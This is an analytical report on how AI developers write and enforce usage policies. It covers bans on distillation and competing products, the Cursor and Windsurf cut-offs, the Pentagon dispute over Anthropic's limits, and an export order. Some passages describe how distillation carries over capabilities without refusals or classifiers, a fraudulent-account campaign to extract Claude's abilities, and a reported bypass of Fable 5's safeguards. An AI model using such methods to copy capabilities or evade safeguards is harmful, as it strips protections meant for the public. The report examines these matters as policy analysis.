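| Severity | Sanctions rise with the harm and the number of earlier violations | Sanctions by rule and by earlier warnings |
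| Custom contracts | Some customers openly do what the policy forbids | The number and type of exceptions granted |
| Uneven monitoring | Detection falls where the developer sees less traffic | Violations found through each channel |
| Selective enforcement | Gaps remain after allowing for everything above | All of these records, by size of customer and by whether the case was public |

### What data would settle the question

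*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) proposed that developers publish regular, structured reports, as social media companies do for takedowns and policy enforcement. Such reports would help show whether enforcement is consistent only if they gave separate figures for businesses and consumers, and for each rule. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total for banned accounts, but the company also uses warnings and suspensions, and a warning is much less serious for a business than a ban.

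Even detailed counts of bans can mislead if the number of violators is unknown. Suppose a developer has 100,000 small customers and 1,000 large ones, and bans 200 small and two large. It has banned 0.2% of each group, which looks even. But suppose 2% of the small customers and 4% of the large ones broke the rules. The developer then banned 10% of the small violators (200 of 2,000) but only 5% of the large ones (two of 40), so a large violator was half as likely to lose access.

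A developer could estimate the number of violators by having reviewers check a random sample of customers from each group, including customers that its classifiers never flagged. That would be expensive, but a few hundred customers would be enough to reveal large differences between groups for common violations. An independent auditor could examine the sample under a confidentiality agreement, so the public would learn the rates but not the companies' names.

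Outsiders could also run a matched test, as fair-housing groups do when they send a landlord pairs of applicants who differ only in race and compare the replies. An auditor could open pairs of accounts, one buying directly from OpenAI and the other going through a router, and send the same forbidden but harmless prompts from both, such as requests for campaign slogans. If the true chances of a sanction were 45% and 9%, about two dozen accounts of each kind would usually be enough to show the difference. If they were 45% and 35%, the auditor would need about 375 of each, by the usual statistical standards.

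This method would work well for comparing channels but much less well for comparing customers of different sizes, because an auditor can't easily pose as a bank that spends millions of dollars a year. Only the developer has the records needed for that comparison. An auditor who tried the matched test on OpenAI without permission would also break its rules on campaigning and probably its rules on unsolicited safety testing.

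## Do the rules protect the public or the developer's own business?

A ban on writing malware protects the public, while a ban on building products that compete with the developer's own protects the developer. Developers argue that the second ban protects the public as well. OpenAI and Anthropic both ban building competing products, and rivalry between AI companies led to several of the best-known decisions to cut off access to a model in 2025 and 2026.

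### What customers may not build

Anthropic restricts competing products more broadly than OpenAI does. Its commercial terms forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing AI models and reselling access without approval. Customers may not help anyone else do so either. OpenAI's contracts have focused on competing models. In its business terms, OpenAI (2023) forbade customers to use outputs to develop AI models that competed with its products, and its May 2025 agreement kept that ban. A company can therefore build a rival to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, on an OpenAI model as long as it doesn't train a competing model. Building a coding tool on Claude may break Anthropic's terms, because Anthropic sells its own, Claude Code.

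Anthropic doesn't apply its clause literally, since it sells Claude to several companies whose coding tools compete with its own. Instead, it chooses which competitors to tolerate. A customer can also become a competitor without changing anything, as the tenant-screening startup would if Anthropic launched a tool for landlords.

The same clause appears in Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, so it binds teachers too, but in practice it matters only to companies that might compete with Anthropic.

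Anthropic hardly needs the clause to drop a rival, because its standard terms let it end an agreement even if the customer hasn't breached it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement didn't allow this, so OpenAI needed a special clause in a large customer's contract to drop that customer without a breach.

### From copying answers to grading them

OpenAI's usage policies now describe the training ban in much more detail. Since 20 November 2026, customers may not use its models or outputs to "generate, prepare, select, or supply training material or signals" for models meant as alternatives to OpenAI's. This covers several ways of learning from a stronger model:

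- **Copying answers:** A company asks an OpenAI model 100,000 questions and trains its own model on the replies. This is distillation in its simplest form.
- **Grading answers:** The company's model writes four answers to each question. An OpenAI model scores them against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and training makes the company's model more likely to produce answers like the best one. None of OpenAI's text enters the training data, but the company's model picks up the OpenAI model's judgement.
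- **Choosing data:** The company has a million documents that people wrote, and an OpenAI model picks the 50,000 most worth training on.

The policy also names labels, rankings, corrections, training tasks and reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises a task and earns rewards).

OpenAI describes the change as a clarification, which is partly fair. A score is an output, so a company that used an OpenAI model to grade its own rival model was probably breaking the earlier terms too. But the ban has clearly widened for companies that supply training data to others. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a data-labelling firm that used an OpenAI model to grade answers and sold the grades to another AI company could argue that it had not developed a model. The new policy applies "even if you do not train the resulting model".

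It also covers outputs that a company collected for another purpose, such as product logs or test results, if someone later uses them for training. A company selling its old chatbot logs would need to know what the buyer planned to do with them.

The tenant-screening startup could break the new rule without wanting to compete with OpenAI. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so the startup might train an open-weight model to write its recommendations instead. If its own staff wrote the training examples, the rule wouldn't stop it. If an OpenAI model wrote them, the startup would be using OpenAI's outputs to replace a model it now pays OpenAI for. OpenAI might accept that a tenant-screening model is no substitute for a general-purpose one, but its policy doesn't define "substitute".

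OpenAI's 2025 agreement makes an exception for models that mainly sort or classify data, provided the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. The startup could therefore use OpenAI's outputs to train a small model that separates complete applications from incomplete ones, and keep it for internal use. Anthropic's rules may be stricter. ConductAtlas summarises Anthropic's November 2026 policy as barring the use of outputs to train any other AI model without prior authorisation, which would include the small classifier.

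### The safety argument and the commercial one

OpenAI's stated reason is that training on its outputs "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". Developers train a model to refuse some requests and run classifiers on their own servers to catch what the model doesn't refuse. A company that trains only on the model's useful answers to security questions can copy much of the skill, but few of the refusals and none of the classifiers. If it then publishes the new model's weights, nobody can restore the missing protection. This is a serious argument for models that can write working exploits.

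The safety argument fits OpenAI's actual rule less well. OpenAI bans copying whether the new model will write exploits or answer questions about parcel deliveries, even if its maker has better safeguards than OpenAI. The exception for classifiers depends on whether the customer sells the model, so a customer may use a harmless spam filter itself but may not sell it. An exception based on safety would depend on what the new model could do.

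The commercial argument is also reasonable. Training a leading model costs a great deal, and a rival that trains on its answers, a practice called distillation, avoids part of that cost. If rivals could do this freely, developers would have less reason to sell access to their best models. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, calls distillation "a first-order competitive risk" for technology suppliers. OpenAI points out that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has similar terms. Because such bans are common in the industry, having one is weak evidence of a developer's motives, and how developers have used the ban is better evidence.

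### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among AI models from several developers. In April 2026 SpaceX, which had recently merged with xAI, got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work (Bloomberg 2026, *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion*). In June it chose to buy, paying in its own shares (Nusca 2026, *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*). In July Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit built Grok 4.5, which Cursor was offering its users by late August (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). The purchase closed on 14 August.

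Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company's custom agreement with Cursor gave it a limited period to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI proposed to shut off access on 12 November, 90 days after the purchase closed, and described this as the latest date it could choose. It would not supply future models in the meantime.

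OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, "based on our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms of service by training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI added that it had to make sure customers used Astra, its forthcoming model, within its terms.

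Neither example concerned Cursor, which had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years. IDC notes that nobody had accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models. But the concern about its new owner was reasonable. SpaceX now controlled both Cursor and Grok, and Cursor handles a lot of code, corrections and debugging sessions that would be good training material for Grok. Public regulators do something similar when they vet the new owner of a bank, but the buyer can normally put its case to the regulator and challenge a refusal in court.

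Musk replied that he "couldn't care less", Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor who had become a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory. He said the companies were talking and that Cursor had for years treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*. Truell also said that OpenAI's models handled only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic, a figure Hart (2026) repeats in *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*. He had reason to make the loss sound small, and it is unclear whether he was counting requests, tokens or money. If the figure is roughly right, the cut-off threatened Cursor's range of models more than its survival. But 5% of a popular editor's traffic could still provide a lot of training data.

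Hours after the announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to provide more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. So Cursor's customers could turn to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, which could gain from OpenAI's caution.

IDC saw the decision mainly as a commercial move. It argued that removing OpenAI's models from a leading rival editor would strengthen Codex, and that OpenAI was willing to lose revenue to control how its best models reached programmers. OpenAI's plan also weakened the safety argument, because programmers could have kept using its models in Cursor by entering their own API keys. OpenAI would then have had a contract with each of them, which makes misuse easier to trace, but its models' answers would still have appeared in an editor that SpaceX owned.

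OpenAI never carried out the shutoff. It extended access when 12 November arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. By then SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build. In a post on X, OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two teams (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*), but it has not explained what that progress was. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on how people could use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

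The reversal is some evidence that OpenAI meant what it said about its terms. A company that only wanted to weaken a competitor to Codex would have had little reason to give that competitor Astra. But the reversal would also make sense if OpenAI had used the threat to get a better price. The companies agreed on a milder solution in about three months. OpenAI could have sought it before giving notice, but waiting was risky because its right to cancel was about to expire.

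### Anthropic's cut-offs in 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar choice a year earlier. In June 2025 Windsurf, another AI code editor, announced that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice. News outlets were reporting at the time that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the full capacity. Its users could still use Claude with their own API keys.

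OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf fell through in July. Another AI company, Cognition, bought it, and the newest Claude models soon returned to the editor. A shortage of computing power probably contributed to Anthropic's decision to cut access, but it would not by itself explain why access returned so soon after the prospective owner changed. Anthropic gave no safety reason for the cut.

IDC contrasts this with the case of Cursor, another editor. Anthropic offered Cursor more capacity after a competitor had bought it. IDC suggests that Anthropic's access to SpaceX's computing power explains the difference, but that is an inference, and Anthropic may simply have had more capacity to offer in 2026. Still, if rival ownership were the whole reason for the Windsurf decision, Cursor should have lost Claude as well.

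In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude through the API. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its ban on building competing products by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that companies across the industry evaluate each other's models. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluation, and later that month the two companies published results from testing each other's models.

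Anthropic could point to a clear rule in this case, and it left open the kind of access most useful to the public. But the safety argument hardly applies, because anything OpenAI's engineers learned from Claude would have gone into a model with OpenAI's own safeguards. The rule mainly kept Anthropic's largest competitor from benefiting from Claude.

### Claude subscriptions in other companies' tools

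In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking outside programs that posed as Claude Code to run on their users' Claude subscriptions. The next month it clarified the same limit in its consumer terms, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*. Subscribers could no longer connect a personal subscription to an agent such as OpenClaw, and Anthropic urged users of such agents to switch to API keys.

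This is mostly an ordinary pricing decision. A subscriber who pays $100 a month and leaves an agent running day and night might use as much of the model as would cost $400 through the API. Anthropic loses money on such subscribers if serving them costs more than $100, and it can limit the loss by allowing subscriptions only in its own applications.

The limit also helps Claude Code. If a programmer can do that $400 of work for $100 in Claude Code but must pay $400 in a rival tool, the rival has to be much better to win the customer. Anthropic applies the limit to everyone, including hobbyists who sell nothing, so it is not aimed only at competitors. But a user who pays the API price can still use the same model in the same tool for the same work, so the limit can't be mainly about what the tool does. The argument about hidden customers, which justifies the ban on unauthorised resellers, is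 much weaker for a person using their own account.

### Copying through fake accounts

The safety argument for banning distillation is strongest when the copying is large and concealed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude and extract its abilities.

| Accused developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
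|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which many honest customers would exceed, so Anthropic could not have found the operation by looking for heavy users. It said it traced the accounts through IP addresses, technical details of the requests and information from other companies. It didn't publish those records, so outsiders can't check which company was behind which account. In the same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models.

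The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a developer gained. A customer-service chatbot that answers 1,000 people an hour would match DeepSeek's total in about six days. The gain depended on the kind of request. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to grade answers against rubrics, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. OpenAI added that use to its ban eight months later.

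DeepSeek and Moonshot release the weights of leading models, so any dangerous skill they copied could end up on computers that no developer can monitor, which is the harm OpenAI's policy describes. Anthropic also has a strong commercial interest in stopping the copying, because the same companies sell cheaper models. Concern for the public or for its sales would each have given Anthropic reason to act.

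### Four tests

Several tests help show whether a rule protects the public or the developer's business. A rule that protects the public should have limits that match the harm to outsiders, and it should apply equally to the developer's rivals and to other customers, including those that look harmless. A developer worried only about misuse should also prefer a milder remedy if it would prevent the misuse, and should not drop its objection just because the customer pays more.

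| Case | Does the rule track a harm to the public? | Does it bind non-rivals? | Was a milder remedy available? | Did money settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Cursor, 2026 | Partly, but nobody had accused Cursor of misuse | The training ban does; the cut-off followed a rival's purchase | Yes, limits on outputs | Unknown, as the terms are secret |
| Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025 | No | No, the cut followed a rival's planned purchase | Yes, longer notice | No, Windsurf had offered to pay |
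| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Hardly | Yes on paper, rarely in practice | Partly used, as testing could continue | No |
| Claude subscriptions in other tools, 2026 | Hardly | Yes | Yes, a higher price for heavy use | Yes, through the API |
| Fake accounts, 2026 | Yes | Yes, for fake accounts | Not an obvious one | No |

The last column can mislead. When payment ends a dispute, as it does for subscriptions, the developer was probably protecting its revenue. When payment doesn't end it, the developer may be protecting the public, or it may care more about keeping a rival weak than about the rival's money. The Windsurf refusal is an example of the latter, because the developer didn't cite any danger to the public.

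The Cursor case is the hardest to classify. OpenAI's fear was plausible, given Musk's own admission, and the eventual solution was aimed at it. But OpenAI also withheld its newest models from a competitor for three months while selling Codex. It could have had both motives, and outsiders would need to see the new contract to know which protections SpaceX accepted and what it paid.

### Refusing to supply a rival under American law

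American companies are generally free to choose their customers. The main limit is section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out competitors. Under that section, a company that isn't a monopolist or close to becoming one can refuse to sell to a rival for almost any reason. Cursor could switch among OpenAI, Anthropic and Grok, and its own 5% figure would make it hard to argue that OpenAI had a monopoly over what Cursor needed.

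Even a monopolist rarely has a duty to deal. The leading exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains. The company had ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth mountain and refused to sell tickets to its rival even at full price. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer edge of liability.

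The federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, set out narrow conditions in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). Cursor would have met some of them:

- **The supplier ended a voluntary and profitable relationship.** OpenAI planned to end one that had lasted nearly four years.
- **It sells the same product to similar customers.** OpenAI supplies other coding tools.
- **Its only conceivable purpose was to give up profit now and earn more later by excluding a competitor.** Cursor would probably have failed here, because Musk's admission gave OpenAI another believable reason.

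Windsurf would have had a better argument about Anthropic's purpose, but Anthropic could have cited its shortage of computing power and would have denied being a monopolist.

The closest parallel to the no-compete terms is a dispute over Facebook, which once barred outside apps that used its programming interfaces from copying its core features. New York and other states sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of their case. On the states' exclusive-dealing theory, the court reasoned that Facebook had left app makers free to work with its competitors and limited only what they did with Facebook's own platform. An AI developer would make the same argument about its API.

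The training ban goes further than Facebook's rule because it limits what customers do with outputs that the contract says they own. A challenger might therefore attack the clause under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements that restrain trade and doesn't require a monopoly. The challenger would still usually have to prove that the clause harmed competition across the market, not just its own business. That would be difficult for a company that can train on human-written data or on an open-weight model's outputs.

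American law would also do little about the price gap between Claude Code and rival tools. In *linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a company with no duty to supply a rival doesn't break the Sherman Act merely by charging it a wholesale price that leaves the rival no room for profit.

### Stricter duties in Europe

European law is stricter with dominant companies. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids abuse of a dominant position, and the European courts have sometimes treated a refusal to supply as an abuse. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), the only large maker of a raw material stopped selling it to a drug company because it had decided to make the drug itself, and the court ruled against the supplier. The case could be cited against a dominant AI developer that cut off a coding tool to promote its own.

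In *Bronner* (1998), the court made it hard for rivals to gain access to something a company had built for its own business. An Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery service. The court required it to show that the service was indispensable, that refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the newspaper, and that the refusal had no objective justification. If OpenAI really served only 5% of Cursor's traffic, Cursor would fail the indispensability requirement.

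In 2025, the court ruled on Google's refusal to admit an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers to Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The court held that when a dominant company has developed a platform for others to use, refusing access can be an abuse even if access isn't indispensable. The company can justify a refusal if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible.

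A complainant would rely on the Android Auto decision because developers built their APIs for other businesses to use. The developer would then have to support its safety argument with evidence. OpenAI could cite xAI's past use of its outputs, but it would also have to explain why the protections it accepted in December weren't available in August. A dominant developer could face a separate complaint about the price gap in coding tools. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the court held that a dominant supplier may commit an abuse by setting wholesale and retail prices that leave equally efficient rivals no margin, even if its product isn't indispensable.

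These competition complaints depend on the developer being dominant, which the European Commission's guidance considers unlikely below a market share of about 40%. With OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese developers selling comparable models, a complainant would struggle to show that any one of them could ignore its competitors. The EU's rules on switching cloud providers apply whether or not a provider is dominant, but they mainly help customers that want to leave.

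No court or competition authority is known to have ruled on whether an AI developer may deny its models to a competitor. In the nearest case, a messaging platform shut out AI developers. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to exclude other companies' general-purpose AI chatbots, while keeping its own assistant in the app. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend those terms. In February 2026 the European Commission told Meta that it also intended to impose temporary measures, and the next month Meta offered to admit rival chatbots in Europe for a fee. The authorities could act quickly because they had a strong case that Meta dominated messaging. The maker of a code editor that lost access to Claude or GPT would have to prove that the model's developer was dominant before anyone examined the reason for the refusal.

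## What happens when a government objects to the developer's rules?

A government can be both a customer and a regulator of an AI developer, and in 2026 the US government acted as both with Anthropic. As a customer, it rejected two of Anthropic's usage rules and shut the company out of defence work after the company refused to drop them. In June it also issued a regulatory order that led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for everyone.

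### Two limits the Pentagon would not accept

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

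The usage policy for this work was looser than the one that applies to the tenant-screening startup. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. It couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery. A safeguard in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block them, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. The company was therefore in much the same position as a developer that has released open weights and can rely only on a licence.

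In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself.

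On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into a procurement rule, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry towards national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

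Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March his under secretary Emil Michael was still negotiating draft contract language with Amodei by email and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

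### Two laws, two courts and two answers

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement laws | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2010 | 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system | Anyone sabotaging or "otherwise manipulating" a product |
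| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Judgment | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In the early rulings, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco sided with Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), but the Washington court refused on 8 April to pause the other designation. Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) that by May Anthropic could keep its contracts with civilian agencies but couldn't sign new ones with the Pentagon.

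In her August judgment, Lin found that the government had little evidence. Its entire rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had kept seeking Anthropic's help with Mythos.

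The Washington court's majority read the 2018 law much more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that even a supplier with no bad motive can be a risk if it can control a product in a way that denies the customer some of its functions. Anthropic argued that it had no remote off switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions indefinitely. It also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential.

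The two courts disagreed partly because they defined risk differently, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. The majority's account fits the order of events, since the department made a demand, set a deadline and acted when Anthropic refused. It doesn't explain why Hegseth told defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including unrelated work, when a department that wanted different terms could have bought from someone else. Lin found that wider ban unlawful in the San Francisco case.

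Neither judgment has ended the dispute. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal against Lin's ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

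The Pentagon hasn't waited for the courts to decide its case with Anthropic. Its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

### Should a company limit what a lawful government does?

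The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and courts interpret them, but nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the public. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, can unintentionally endanger an operation. Wang's argument that the final say belongs to the organisation that takes an action and answers for it applies much better to an army than to the startup's landlords.

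The practical worry is also reasonable. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander can't wait for a software supplier to answer the phone during an attack. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are vague enough that an officer might abandon a lawful operation for fear of breaching the contract.

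Anthropic replies that refusing to sell is different from controlling the buyer. Its lawyer argued that a department that doesn't trust Claude can decide not to buy it. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to one of them. Anthropic also knows how its own model fails, much as an aircraft maker knows the speed at which a wing will break. It disclosed both limits in advance, and while they were in force the department gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

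The accountability argument is strongest against a supplier that could interfere with a mission in progress. Nobody in the San Francisco case disputed that Anthropic lacked the technical means to do so, and the real-time call would have applied only to exceptions. The argument is weaker against a restriction that the buyer can read before signing, if other suppliers exist. If every capable developer insisted on the same limits, a few companies would be deciding what the state could do. The Pentagon's ability to move most of its classified work in about six months suggests that this was not the case.

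The accountability argument also doesn't justify penalising a supplier for refusing to sell on the government's terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, concluded that Congress hadn't meant the 2018 law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a trade association for technology companies, similarly argues that if the ruling stands, any supplier willing to enforce the usage terms of its commercial licence against the department could count as a supply-chain risk.

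### What the current policies allow governments to do

Both developers' November policies let them treat governments differently from other customers. The Pentagon's January rule would leave them much less discretion to do so.

| Text | What a government customer may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies, November 2026 | National security and intelligence work that OpenAI has approved | OpenAI |
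| Anthropic's Usage Policy, November 2026 | Whatever a tailored contract allows | Anthropic |
| Hegseth's memo, January 2026 | Anything lawful | The department, within the law |

Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities", but only if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequately address the potential harms. It therefore considers both whether a use is lawful and whether it is safe enough, while the Pentagon's rule requires only that it be lawful. Like Anthropic, OpenAI considers more than legality when it decides whether to grant an exception.

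Without a tailored contract, an army could do little of its core work with Claude. Anthropic's published policy forbids building software for targeting or fire control, even when a soldier makes every decision. It also forbids using Claude to track people without their consent, including for battlefield management. The two limits Anthropic defended in court are far narrower than these bans, so it had already conceded a great deal to the Pentagon. The public learned many of the details only because the dispute went to court.

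Exceptions can also be ordinary. A public health agency has good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from an anonymous account. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for its work.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published, Amodei called the safety layer in that deal "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's loss, so his description needs independent support. But he had identified a real difficulty, which is that a developer that accepts "any lawful use" cannot ban something lawful in the contract without contradicting that clause. It can still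 write limits that repeat existing law, or control what the model does by technical means.

A June 2026 presidential memo went further. According to Constantin, it requires suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. A developer that discovered a serious violation would therefore need permission from the customer's own government to suspend the service, and might also need permission to fix a flaw in the model.

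The two memos take away much of a developer's power as a private regulator. The January memo stops it from writing rules stricter than the law, and the June memo stops it from using suspension as a punishment. Anthropic already couldn't inspect what the Pentagon did with Claude. A developer selling to the military would be left mainly with the choice of whether to sign. Neither memo, as described, restricts the terms on which a civilian agency such as the CDC buys a model.

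### An order about foreign nationals

Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether they lived in the United States or abroad. The ban included Anthropic's own noncitizen employees. Late that evening, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

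A rule about some users led to a shutdown for all of them because Anthropic couldn't tell which users the rule covered. It sees the startup's account but not the landlords who use the tool, and the startup probably doesn't know their nationality either. Identity checks that confirm a name wouldn't settle the question, since an American driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship.

Serving only American companies wouldn't have worked either. If 7% of the people who work for American companies were foreign nationals, spread randomly across companies, a company with 50 employees would have only about a 3% chance of employing none (0.93^50). Anthropic would have had to check individual employees at almost every customer, and its own foreign staff would still have lost access to the models they worked on.

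Indian developers lost the models overnight, with no time to prepare, as did Legion, the legal-software company that later sued the government. Legion could have switched to Opus 4.8 if its software allowed a quick change of model. Anthropic had no equivalent for companies that had chosen Fable 5 for work that weaker models did badly. Vetted customers also lost Mythos 5, which some had used to find security flaws before attackers did.

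### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had told the company that they acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which keep the strongest hacking abilities of Mythos 5 from the general public.

Anthropic thought the bypass was narrow and would unlock those abilities in only one situation. It added that the same technique could draw similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government hadn't restricted. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people, developers could hardly release new models at all. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

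The government had a serious concern, however. Anthropic itself had called Mythos too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5's safeguards made it acceptable to sell to the public. If somebody had found a way round them, officials had reason to act before others copied the method. The security researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes, thought the company had invited the order by describing its product as a weapon.

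But restricting the models by nationality was a poor way to address that concern. An American criminal could still use the same bypass, and the rule also blocked harmless users, such as a Canadian lawyer editing a contract. Requiring Anthropic to repair the safeguard would have addressed the problem more directly. The Commerce Department may have chosen a nationality rule because export controls were the legal power it had available.

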